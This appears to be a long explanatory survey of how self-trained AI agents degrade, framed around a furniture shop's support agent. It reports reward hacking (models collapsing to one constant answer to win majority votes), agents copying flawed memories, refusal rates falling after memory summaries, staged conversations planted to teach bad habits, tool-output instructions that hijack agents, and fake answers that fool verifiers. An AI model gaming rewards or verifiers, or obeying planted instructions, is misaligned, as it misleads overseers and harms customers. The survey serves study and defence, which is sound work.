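| 3 | 20% | 80% | 0.84 |

The self-reward rises identically for both agents, so a team that watched only this number could not tell which one was getting worse.

The change each round is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. The last factor, 2p − 1, is also the J of a three-vote majority, so the vote is a misleading verifier on any question the agent usually gets wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) derives the same expression for actual reward training, where it is the average update to the model's internal score for an answer.

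Voting among an agent's sampled answers favors whichever answer it gives most often, right or wrong. With more than two possible answers, the right one can benefit even if the agent gives it less than half the time. For example, if the agent gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time, a vote among three samples with ties broken at random picks the right answer about 42% of the time.

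Rewarding a model for confidence has a similar effect. He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using an entropy-based reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its top answer changed between right and wrong.

Training can have a better effect on other questions. In a further test, the model was trained on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. Its answers to two problems outside the training set still went from wrong to right. Greater confidence helps on any problem where the model's confident answer is correct, even if its confident answer to the training problem is wrong.

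### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote over 32 attempts at each question. The model's accuracy on held-out competition problems peaked at about twice its starting level. On two of the three training sets, the model matched one trained with the correct answers.

The third set, DAPO, had 17,398 harder problems. In training on this set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three-quarters of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached. Then the self-reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped, while held-out accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to answer every question with nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer.

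If an agent is rewarded when an attempt agrees with the majority of its attempts, it can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer every time, whatever the question.

Better settings seem to delay collapse rather than prevent it. He et al. tuned five self-reward methods, varying the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable combination of settings collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

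In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions by majority vote. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. The paper prints two of its answers from step 846, one to a question about a sucrose solution (correct answer 68.4 grams) and one to a question about a moment of inertia (correct answer an algebraic expression). In both cases the model's working contained the correct result, but its final answer was 0. Because all its other attempts also ended in 0, this answer matched the majority and earned full reward.

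### Votes and confidence collapse differently

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of failure on the same problem, which asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model trained by majority vote worked out that 109 + 33 = 142, then gave 0 as its answer. The model trained to minimise entropy repeated itself until it reached its length limit. Repetition earns a high confidence reward because each repeated word is easy to predict.

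The formula used to reward confidence affects which shortcut appears. He et al. found that multiplying word probabilities led to very short answers, since every extra word lowers the product. Averaging entropy over the words led to longer answers, because a long run of predictable words brings the average down. If rewards are based on confidence, a team could therefore track answer length and repetition. If they are based on votes, it could track the share of different questions that receive the same answer.

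The evidence conflicts on self-certainty. He et al. found it among the slowest methods to degrade, with no collapse during one pass through the data. Rahman et al. saw it collapse in every setting they tried. He et al. tuned each method separately, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why more questions can make it worse

Ding starts from a finding by He and colleagues that self-training was stable on up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking on 512 or more, even though more training data usually helps a model.

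Ding's explanation is that each update changes two things. If the furniture agent practises on a complaint about a scratched table, its answers about scratched tables become more settled, but its general inclination to offer refunds also shifts a little. With N kinds of complaint, each kind gets 1/N of the training, but every kind shifts the general inclination. Doubling N therefore halves the speed at which individual answers settle, while the general inclination changes as fast as before.

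While answers are unsettled, a small lean towards refunds changes some of the votes, and the changed votes strengthen the lean. In the three-vote model, this continues as long as the agent gives its preferred answer less than about 79% of the time. Above that level, the shared lean dies out. Collapse occurs if the lean grows large enough to flip answers before they settle, which gives a critical number of questions:

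N(critical) ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

Here δ is the small random lean at the start, λ is how strongly the shared inclination affects each answer, and F(a) is the push p(1 − p)(2p − 1) at the model's starting confidence a. The maximum push, F*, is about 0.096. In simulations where the model initially preferred one answer 62% to 38% and λ was 0.1, the tipping point was about 540 questions, and halving λ more than quadrupled that number.

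Ding also tested the mechanism in a small neural network that compared sums of digits. A version built to cancel out the shared push never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added the push back. The best predictor based on the untrained network correctly placed the risk of collapse above or below 50% in only 71% of cases, and it mostly underestimated the risk. The shop therefore couldn't use the formula to calculate a safe number of complaints, but the formula does explain why a full launch can fail after a small pilot succeeds.

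### What keeps self-training stable

The simplest remedy is to stop training before performance declines. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems with their correct answers and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. The resulting model was also close to its best on every other test. This method needs a few trustworthy labels, but far fewer than ordinary training does.

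They also took the majority answers from the starting model once and never updated them. This kept training stable and performed about as well as updating the votes continually. In another experiment, they trained only on the easiest third of the problems. The model kept improving over three passes and ended up performing about as well as one trained on the full set with correct answers. They could choose the easy problems by how strongly the starting model's votes agreed, so the method needs no labels.

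Zhang and colleagues tried to make the marks less dependent on the current model. Their first method asks each question in two wordings and uses the majority answer to one wording to mark the attempts at the other. Training with this method was stable on one training set but still collapsed on DAPO. Their second method takes the votes from a teacher, a copy of the model being trained that follows its changes slowly. Training with this method stayed stable on both sets. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B after training on DAPO.

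| Source of reward | School problems | 500 competition problems | AMC contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.2% | 71.2% | 21.1% |
| Self-certainty | 44.8% | 68.4% | 35.4% |
| Low entropy | 82.8% | 76.6% | 43.4% |
| Majority vote | 64.1% | 73.4% | 40.8% |
| Two wordings | 75.9% | 73.8% | 43.8% |
| Slow teacher | 91.9% | 77.8% | 48.5% |
| Correct answers | 85.1% | 83.6% | 52.9% |

Learning from the slow teacher even beat learning from the correct answers on the easiest test, but the untrained model did much worse there than on harder problems, so some of that gain probably came from learning the expected format. On both harder tests, learning from the correct answers worked best. With the larger Qwen3-8B, completely freezing the teacher lowered the school score from 94.0% to 88.4%, so some updating seems to help.

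Another option is to reward the reasoning as well as the final answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) rewards attempts whose intermediate steps consistently point to their conclusion. On a standard mathematics benchmark, a small Llama model trained this way scored 51.2%, compared with 51.8% for GRPO with correct answers.

The results also depend on the starting model. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, majority voting at first worked only for a model with extra mathematical training. A small Llama model began to benefit after they trained it on worked examples with full reasoning, and it benefited more if it had also been trained on a large amount of mathematical text. Training on the final solutions alone did not help.

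Forcing an agent to vary its answers may not keep them accurate. Ding added a bonus for giving a balanced mix of answers across questions, which prevented collapse in the simplified model. The neural network also kept its answers balanced, but they followed a pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy fell to chance. In the shop, an agent required to offer refunds half the time could meet that target by refunding every customer who writes in the morning.

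### Repeated training on generated text

A related failure, called "model collapse", can occur without a reward. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on text written by the previous one. The models first lost information about rare cases, then confused concepts and lost most of their variety. Given a passage about church towers, a ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

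Self-reward training actively favours the leading answer, but when each agent learns from conversations written by the previous one, chance alone can remove rare cases. Suppose one support conversation in 10,000 concerns a wardrobe that might tip over. Each new agent trains only on 10,000 conversations written by the previous agent, and reproduces their frequencies perfectly. On average, one of those conversations will be about the wardrobe, but there is a 37% chance that none will. In that case, neither the next agent nor its successors will learn about the problem. After ten generations, the chance that the case has disappeared is about 84%.

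Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) pointed out in *Fairness Feedback Loops* that overall performance can appear to improve while performance on minority data gets worse.

In the main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that models collapsed when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it accumulated alongside the original human data. They argued that accumulation is more realistic because in practice new text adds to existing text rather than replacing it.

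A simple calculation shows why keeping the old data helps. Suppose each generation estimates the average repair cost from a batch of records that the last generation invented, and sampling one batch adds a random error with variance v. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and the variance is 10v after ten generations. If the shop keeps everything, the second batch is only half of the data and adds v/4, the third adds v/9, and so on. The total is

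v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < 1.65v

however many generations follow. The training set has to keep growing, though, and the calculation assumes that errors are random. If every generation underestimates the cost of repairing leather, keeping the old data dilutes the mistake but does not correct it.

Checking generated data can do more, because it adds information the generating model lacked. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Model Collapse* on a matrix calculation and on news summaries. Both tasks showed model collapse without checking, and even imperfect verifiers could prevent it. But a verifier that rejects anything unfamiliar would speed up the loss of rare cases, so the shop would need to measure separately how often the verifier wrongly rejects them.

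Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far these results apply to reward training. For example, keeping the original conversations would preserve the wardrobe case in the shop's data, but it wouldn't stop a majority vote from rewarding the wrong advice about it.

### When self-training can help

Self-training helps only if the answers a model favours as a judge are right more often than the answers it produces on average. Shafayat and colleagues call this a positive generation-verification gap. Such a gap is plausible where checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with some puzzles. They report early evidence that self-verification on such tasks can keep improving a model without the usual collapse.

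The gap also has to last, which is unlikely if the judge shares the generator's mistakes. Suppose 70% of the agent's replies about the returns period are right, 25% misread the policy in the same way, and 5% contain careless slips. As a judge, the agent accepts 90% of the right replies and 10% of those with slips, but it accepts every misreading because it misreads the policy in the same way. Each round, the next agent copies the accepted replies.

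After one round, accuracy rises from 70% to 71% because most of the slips are gone. But the judge still rejects 10% of the right replies and none of the misread ones, so accuracy falls to 69% in the second round and 49% by the tenth.

If that judge is replaced with an equally lenient one that doesn't share the misreading, accuracy rises every round and reaches about 80% by the tenth. The new judge also accepts 90% of right replies and, at the start, 85% of wrong ones, but it accepts every kind of wrong reply equally often. The two judges have identical error rates at launch, so to tell them apart the shop would have to check whether each accepts the agent's most common mistakes. That check would need evidence the agent did not write, such as the delivery date in the order records.

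## How do errors build up in an agent's prompts and memory?

An agent with frozen weights can still learn through changes to its prompt and memory. It searches its memory for cases like the current one, tends to copy what it finds, and then saves the new conversation to memory. One false lesson can therefore produce records that seem to confirm it.

### One wrong refund rule in four conversations

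Suppose the furniture shop's agent saves a transcript, the customer's rating and a short lesson after every conversation.

1. A customer reports that a £15 lamp arrived broken. The agent refunds it without asking for a photograph, which is sensible at that price, and gets five stars. It saves the lesson "When a customer reports damage, refund at once", which leaves out the price.
2. Another customer has a scratch on a £600 table. The agent finds the lesson and refunds the full price, although a £20 repair kit would have fixed the scratch. It gets five stars and saves "Refund scratched furniture in full".
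3. A customer thinks her new sofa looks darker than it did in the photograph. Nothing is damaged, but the lamp and the table are the closest cases in memory, so the agent refunds the sofa. It gets five stars again and saves a third lesson, about refunding items that look wrong.
4. Staff discover the three lessons and delete them. The next customer has a bed frame that wobbles because a bolt is missing. The agent retrieves the old transcripts, sees that refunds earned five stars, and works out the deleted rule again.

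All the ratings were sincere. The error began when a summary left out one condition, and each later refund made the rule look better supported.

### Agents copy what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how closely three agents copied outputs stored in their memory. One agent answered questions about medical records by writing code, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network of household devices. The more closely a retrieved request resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the output stored with that request. The researchers call this "experience-following". It helps when the stored output is right, but it also spreads errors.

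They then varied what each agent could add to its memory. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent saves | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a language-model judge accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| What a check against the known answer accepts | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

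Saving everything was worse than saving nothing new in all three cases, though the difference was tiny for network attacks. The judge helped a lot with medical records, but the driving agent did worse with it than with a fixed memory. The last row represents a careful human reviewer, which a live agent seldom has for every task.

Xiong and colleagues isolated the effect of stored mistakes by comparing each driving agent with a copy that retrieved the same cases but saw the correct path instead of the stored one. When the agent saved everything, or everything the judge accepted, it fell further behind the copy as the run went on. With strict checking, it eventually caught up.

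*Hippo* (2026), a paper on a memory system of the same name, found a similar decline in an agent that saved lessons from all its attempts without consolidating them. The agent's performance first rose, then fell below that of an agent with no memory. One reason is that a correct result can hide flawed reasoning, so even a lesson from a success may be wrong.

A single false belief in an agent's memory can lower its performance. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), one agent's memory file contained the belief that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. The agent was among the weakest tower builders in its group, and its score rose significantly when the researchers erased the belief.

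Even after an agent erases a false rule, it may infer the rule again from records of the actions that the rule shaped. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They propose keeping the records but never storing the rules. For each task, the agent either reads relevant records directly or draws temporary guidance from them, which it discards afterwards.

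The tests covered simulated housework, online shopping and science experiments, with three models. Temporary guidance beat the other three memory designs in eight of the nine combinations of task and model, though sometimes by less than the variation between runs. The exception was Gemma-4 on the science tasks, where keeping both records and rules worked best. With Llama-4-Scout on the same tasks, an agent that kept both succeeded only 7.2% of the time, compared with 9.4% for a basic agent without memory, 20.0% for records alone and 30.6% for temporary guidance.

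The evidence that errors reproduce is weaker. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier rules and later ones, which fit their account but don't prove it. Their design also keeps the transcripts, so the fourth conversation in the furniture shop could still happen.

### Safety can decline too

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether ordinary experience can weaken an agent's refusal to do harm. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of routine software repairs and summarised the strategies that had helped. With those summaries in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

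A second experiment tested situations much like the furniture shop's. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings followed by a new request. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, chose what had scored well before over what the user or business needed in more than 60% of cases. In one case, a medical agent whose calming advice had earned good ratings told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without the histories, none of the models gave an unsafe response. The researchers designed the histories to elicit this behavior, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often it happens in practice.

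They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It stayed stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Each test used only ten requests, so the exact timing is uncertain, but a single conversation seems to have been enough to cause the collapse. By contrast, when Shao and colleagues tracked models that trained their own weights, safety declined gradually.

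The simplest remedy tested, an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently, raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9% and cut unsafe responses in the rating experiment from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. Both rates remained far from those measured without memory.

### Clinical prompts that got worse with revision

Repeated edits to a prompt can do harm even when the feedback is accurate. In February 2026, Cagan, Fard and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital published *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*. They studied Pythia, a system of agents that revises its own instructions for finding symptoms in doctors' notes. They used 400 notes that clinicians had labelled, half for development and half for validation. Shortness of breath appeared in 23% of the notes, chest pain in 12%, and brain fog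 from Long COVID in 3%.

Pythia began with only the symptom's name as its prompt. In each of seven rounds, one agent classified the development notes, others explained its mistakes, and another rewrote the prompt, broadening the description if the system had missed too many cases or adding exclusions if it had raised too many false alarms. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B.

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines sensitivity (the share of true cases found) with precision (the share of alarms that are right). On the validation notes, it fell for every symptom:

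| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, round 1 | F1, round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |

For brain fog, sensitivity swung between 1 and 0. In rounds 3 and 6 the system found no cases, yet its accuracy was still 95% to 97%. Only about six of the 200 validation notes mentioned brain fog, so a prompt that always answers "no" is right about 194 times, or 97%, even though its sensitivity and F1 are both zero. A team that tracked only accuracy would have thought the system was working well.

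According to the paper, the instability was worse for rarer symptoms. That is true of the swings in sensitivity, but the F1 score fell 45% for shortness of breath and only 17% for chest pain, which is rarer.

Pythia already had one safeguard: if a new prompt scored worse on the development notes than the previous one, the system restored the previous prompt and tried a different revision. Cagan and colleagues then tested two more safeguards. One was a guiding agent that monitored the revisions for stalled progress and sent them in a new direction. For brain fog, this produced the best development score, 0.47, but a validation score of zero. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the guiding agent made the swings worse. According to Cagan and colleagues' paper, the agent reduced the swings on the development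 notes but fitted the prompt too closely to those notes.

The remedy that worked was a selector agent, which picked the prompt with the best development score after all seven rounds had finished. This prevented the collapse and gave F1 scores of 0.25, 0.72 and 0.75 for the three symptoms. The agent chose the round 1 prompt each time, so it used none of the later rounds' changes. For brain fog, it missed a better prompt from round 2, which would have scored 0.44.

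The evidence against active guidance comes mostly from those few brain-fog notes, since the guided system also reached 0.75 on shortness of breath. The case for keeping every old version of a prompt is stronger, because a team can't return to a good version it hasn't kept.

### Edits that repair one answer and break another

The clinical system scored each prompt once, as many other systems do. Suppose a new prompt fixes 12 of the furniture shop's 200 test conversations and breaks 9. The score rises by 1.5 points and the system keeps the edit, even though the edit broke nearly as many conversations as it fixed. Some of the 12 fixes may also have been luck.

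Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, checked for both problems in four methods by which agents revise their own memory systems. They retested an unchanged system to measure the ordinary variation between tests, and at least half of the accepted improvements were no larger than that variation. In one method, MemPro, a third of the initial failures became correct on a second try without any edit. Only 26% to 40% of its initial failures, depending on the benchmark, came from a part of the memory system that an edit could fix.

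Aiming edits at the stage causing most failures helped only partly. In two of the methods, 17 of 28 such edits raised the score, compared with 1 of 42 other edits. But the well-aimed edits broke just as many correct answers overall, largely because every question used the components they changed. Over successive rounds, edits fixed fewer wrong answers but kept breaking correct ones.

Fang and colleagues then changed MemPro in three ways. They told the agent which failures recurred, let it narrow an edit that had broken something, and kept an edit only if its lasting fixes outnumbered the lasting failures it caused. Accuracy on new questions rose by about 3 to 5 points, and results varied much less between runs.

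### Gates on when to edit

Another approach is to edit the prompt less often. *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (Xu, 2026) borrows three ideas from proportional-integral-derivative controllers, which engineers use for tasks such as keeping an oven at a set temperature. After each step, the agent observes an error e, which is 1 if the feedback marks its answer wrong and 0 otherwise. A gate determines whether to call the editor, a language model that rewrites the prompt.

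The proportional gate reacts to the current error. It calls the editor when

e ≥ τ(P)

With τ(P) = 1, that means after every reported mistake.

The integral gate accumulates evidence. It keeps a running total,

A(next) = αA + e

and calls the editor when the total reaches a threshold, τ(I). It then resets the total to zero. Xu sets α to 0.9, so old errors gradually count for less, and τ(I) to 1.5. A short sequence of errors gives:

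| Step | Error e | Total A | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Wait |
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 | Wait |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | Wait |
| 4 | 1 | 1.73 | Edit, then reset A to 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Wait |
| 6 | 1 | 1.00 | Wait |

One isolated error never triggers an edit. Starting from zero, two errors trigger one if they are at most six steps apart, since 0.9⁶ + 1 is 1.53 but 0.9⁷ + 1 is only 1.48.

The derivative gate starts an edit in the same way but then watches what happens. It compares the average error over the five steps after the edit with the average over the five steps before, and restores the old prompt if

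average after − average before ≥ τ(D)

Xu sets τ(D) to 0.15. With five observations, one extra error raises the average by 0.2, so it is enough to undo the edit.

Xu tested the gates on three small tasks of 120 steps each, with five random seeds. In one, the agent had to learn whether odd numbers were red or blue while the rule reversed three times. In another, it guessed a hidden number that sometimes jumped. These are the results for Qwen3-14B when 10% of the feedback was corrupted:

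| Gate | Colour accuracy | Editor calls | Average error in number guess | Editor calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 90.2% | 20.2 | 4.70 | 63.8 |
| Integral | 89.7% | 10.0 | 4.38 | 39.2 |
| Derivative | 83.3% | 7.4 | 10.66 | 18.8 |

Without any edits, colour accuracy was 47.8%. TextGrad, an established method for improving prompts, reached 88.0%. On the number task, it had an average error of 5.20 and needed 105 calls.

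The integral gate halved the editor calls on the colour task with almost no loss of accuracy. The accuracy gap between it and the proportional gate is well within the variation between seeds, so it didn't clearly improve accuracy. Reacting to every reported mistake may have done little harm because the editor always saw up to eight recent observations, so a single false report could not dominate.

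The tasks are far simpler than customer service. Each has one hidden answer, and the corruption is random. Even in this simple setting, after one false report there is a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of another within six steps, so the integral gate will sometimes edit a correct prompt.

A gate that counts errors also fails when the feedback is consistently wrong in the agent's favour. Every refund in the furniture shop earned five stars, so if the shop counts low ratings as errors, e stays at zero and none of the gates would correct the refund rule.

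### Testing a lesson before saving it

Falsification-gated memory, from November 2026, treats each lesson as a hypothesis and looks for cases where it fails. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) require a lesson to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect, and how to check. The agent then tries the same tasks with and without the lesson, using matching random seeds where possible so that luck affects both attempts equally.

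Repeating the comparison over several seeds shows whether a gain lasts. Suppose the furniture shop tests two lessons:

| Lesson | Change in score with each of five seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a repair kit for small scratches | +0.12, +0.08, +0.11, +0.09, +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Apologise twice before offering anything | +0.30, −0.15, +0.05, −0.20, +0.10 | +0.02 |

Judged on the first seed alone, the second lesson would look better. In tests, Tang and colleagues found that the lessons they accepted usually helped with nearly every seed, while many rejected ones helped with some seeds and hurt with others.

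By default, a lesson must pass tests on three sets of cases:

- On 8 cases where it should help, it must raise the average score by at least 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- On 16 cases chosen to expose its limits, it may fail at most 5% of the time. One failure in 16 is already 6.25%, so in practice it must not fail at all.
- On 16 cases that the agent already handles well, it may lower the average score by at most 0.01.

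If the failures share a pattern, the system narrows the lesson once and tests it again. One agent learned to edit the existing calendar entry whenever a user mentioned rescheduling. The lesson raised the agent's average score by 10.4 points out of 100, but the agent failed 3 of the 16 difficult cases, such as requests for a second event. The narrower version applied only when there was exactly one matching event and the user wanted to change its time. With this version, the agent gained 7.6 points and failed none of the difficult cases.

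The share of saved lessons that later proved harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6% when the researchers removed the difficult cases, and was 9.4% when a language-model judge replaced the automatic checks. Success on a set of web tasks also fell without the difficult cases, from 39.8% to 37.4%, so stricter testing did not reduce performance on these tasks.

Sixteen cases are still few, since a lesson that fails 10% of the time has about a 19% chance of passing all of them. The tests also take many runs, up to 80 for a few lines of text if 40 cases are each tried with and without the lesson. They must also measure the right thing. A check based on cost and fairness would probably reject the missing-bolt refund rule, but one based on star ratings would let it through. The same idea extends to statistical tests for admitting a whole new policy.

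### Planted experiences

An attacker can exploit the same cycle. If an agent saves conversations from the public, someone with an ordinary account can stage one that looks like a success but teaches a bad habit. The agent may then retrieve that conversation when serving other customers, copy the habit, and save new records that look like independent support for it. Unlike a poisoned vote, the staged conversation can take effect without retraining. Shao and colleagues' experiment with invented histories suggests how strongly such records can influence a model, although the researchers placed the histories directly in the prompt and didn't have to get them past a filter.

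Falsification tests can block some bad lessons before the agent saves them. One lesson that Tang and colleagues rejected was to obey urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It helped on several ordinary tasks but failed 5 of the 16 difficult cases, which included attempts to hijack the agent through such instructions.

Provenance rules limit the damage from errors that get through. The shop could record which conversation and account each entry came from, and which older entries the agent had read when writing it. Staff who delete the lamp lesson could then find and remove the table and sofa records too. Fang and colleagues found that recording the source of each memory caused no measurable loss of accuracy. The shop could also require support from several unrelated accounts before a lesson applies to everyone.

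*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to the rules that decide whether an agent may take an action. A language model proposes each rule, and a fixed program checks that it doesn't contradict the others. The rule takes effect only after enough evidence supports it, and stops applying if later feedback contradicts it.

Expiry rules remove entries that nobody has challenged. Xiong and colleagues tested one rule that deletes entries the agent has rarely retrieved during a set period, and another that deletes entries if the tasks that used them scored badly on average. With exact checks on the results, the score-based rule raised accuracy on medical records from 38.9% to 42.7%. Using both rules gave 42.9% and cut the memory from 1,012 entries to 248. But when a language-model judge supplied the scores, the score-based rule lowered accuracy on network attacks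 from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because it sometimes deleted useful entries based on the judge's scores.

Neither rule would remove the refund lesson if the scores came from customers, because the agent uses it often and customers rate the results highly. A fixed expiry date would at least force the shop to recheck the lesson against order records and costs. Deleting rarely used entries could also remove the only entry about a wardrobe that might tip over, so staff would have to mark such entries as exempt.

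## How can feedback be checked before the agent learns from it?

A gate on prompts or memories is only as reliable as the scores it uses. In the furniture shop, those scores come from customers, a script and sometimes another model. To check them before training on them, the shop has to know where each score came from and compare a sample with judgments it trusts. It can then use a score unchanged, correct it, give it less weight or leave it out.

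### Keep a record of each signal

The shop should store each score with the conversation, the customer's account, the version of the agent that replied, and the name, version and settings of whatever produced the score. The shop needs the account to spot a reseller who votes 200 times.

The settings of checking software can greatly affect its results. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four configurations of software that checks mathematical answers. Two of them used the same library with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. A routine software upgrade could change the shop's reward overnight, even if no one changed the agent.

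The record should also distinguish a rejection from a missing verdict. One of Xin's configurations never rejected a right answer it could read, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of right answers. If the training program scores a crash as zero, the agent learns to avoid good replies because of a software fault.

### An audit of 200 replies

Suppose experienced staff label the agent's replies as good or bad, without seeing the verifier's verdicts, until they have 100 of each. If the verifier accepted 3 of the bad replies and rejected 10 of the good ones, its false positive rate is about 3%, its false negative rate is about 10%, and J is 0.87.

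Both rates are uncertain because the samples are small. The false positive rate, based on three accepted replies in a sample of 100, has a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%. The interval for the false negative rate is 4.9% to 17.6%. Even if both rates were at the top of their intervals, J would be about 0.74, so training would still push in the right direction on replies like these.

The interval does not account for replies the agent has not yet produced. Suppose one bad reply in 1,000 contains a phrase that the verifier always accepts. There is a 90% chance that none of the 100 bad replies contains it. If training later spreads the phrase to half of all bad replies, the false positive rate rises to about 51%.

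Staff also need to label bad replies that the verifier rejected. If they review only accepted replies, they measure the share of those that are bad, which depends on the agent's accuracy as well as the verifier's. With the error rates above, that share is below 1% when the agent is right 80% of the time, but almost 5% when it is right 40% of the time.

The two rates also correct the overall pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening:

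true share of good replies = (share accepted − FP) / J

If the verifier accepts 75% of all replies, about (0.75 − 0.03)/0.87 = 83% are good. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 90%, however many replies the verifier has scored. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false negative rate, so labelling more good replies would narrow the interval fastest. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten replies of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labelling. A shop more worried about reward hacking would label more bad replies instead.

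Some audits need no human labels. Xin took answers known to be right and rewrote them without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so every rejection was a mistake. The four configurations accepted 53.8% to 95.2% of these rewrites. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the mistaken rejections, and these are easy to fix.

Rewrites that do change an answer's meaning can reveal false positives. One checker allowed an error of 0.01%, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the right answer was 10,000 or more. Its average false positive rate on this test, 16%, doesn't reveal that threshold. The shop could test a refund checker by replacing "£249" with "£249.00", which it should accept, and then with "£250", which it should reject.

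### Error rates by type of verifier

In their October 2026 synthesis, Gupta and Joshi collect measured error rates for the main types of verifier.

| Verifier | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checkers | 7% to 14% of right answers in mathematics, 42% to 65% in general science | In mathematics, at most 1% of accepted answers were wrong |
| Software tests | 61.9% of repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution | An attacker found a wrong patch that passed on 28.5% of sampled software-repair tasks |
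| A language-model judge, competition mathematics | 16.2% of right answers | 33.6% of wrong answers |
| AceMath-7B, a model trained to score mathematics | 39.2% of right answers | 2.0% of wrong answers, which researchers had made artificially |

The rows are not directly comparable. The 28.5% figure is the share of tasks on which a deliberate search succeeded, so ordinary training might reward wrong patches much less often. As a rough guide, answer checkers reject too much and judges accept too much, but AceMath-7B and the machine-written tests are exceptions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a verifier checks and who built it, so the shop would have to measure the errors of its own verifier.

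A judge's average performance can also hide the kinds of answers that trigger wrong verdicts. On average, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted 80.6% of answers that consisted only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, and GPT-4o wrongly accepted 14.6%.

### Find the weak spots before the agent does

Staff can find such triggers by comparing the bad replies that the verifier accepted with those it rejected, and looking for wording or formats that only the accepted ones share. The conditional advantage defined by Egashira and colleagues then helps to rank these candidates, since rewarding a common phrase does the most damage when the phrase tends to accompany bad replies. Their screening used 16 attempts at each of 576 problems and found 509 three-word phrases common enough to consider. The method needs one batch of accurately scored replies and no trial training, but it covers only phrases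 the agent already uses.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers against deliberate attacks, using 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 mathematics problems. These included lone symbols, gibberish and instructions addressed to the verifier. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 61.6% of one kind, which imitated an explanation of the answer.

One small judge accepted 23.6% of answers containing only an empty symbol, yet the model trained against it never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues suspect the model was too weak to discover it. So the absence of exploits during training is poor evidence that a verifier will be reliable with a more capable agent.

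### Audits go out of date

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had the same verifier models judge solutions from 15 generator models without access to the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. If it accepted 95% of the right solutions from each, J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) would be 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and 0.12 for Qwen3-32B's.

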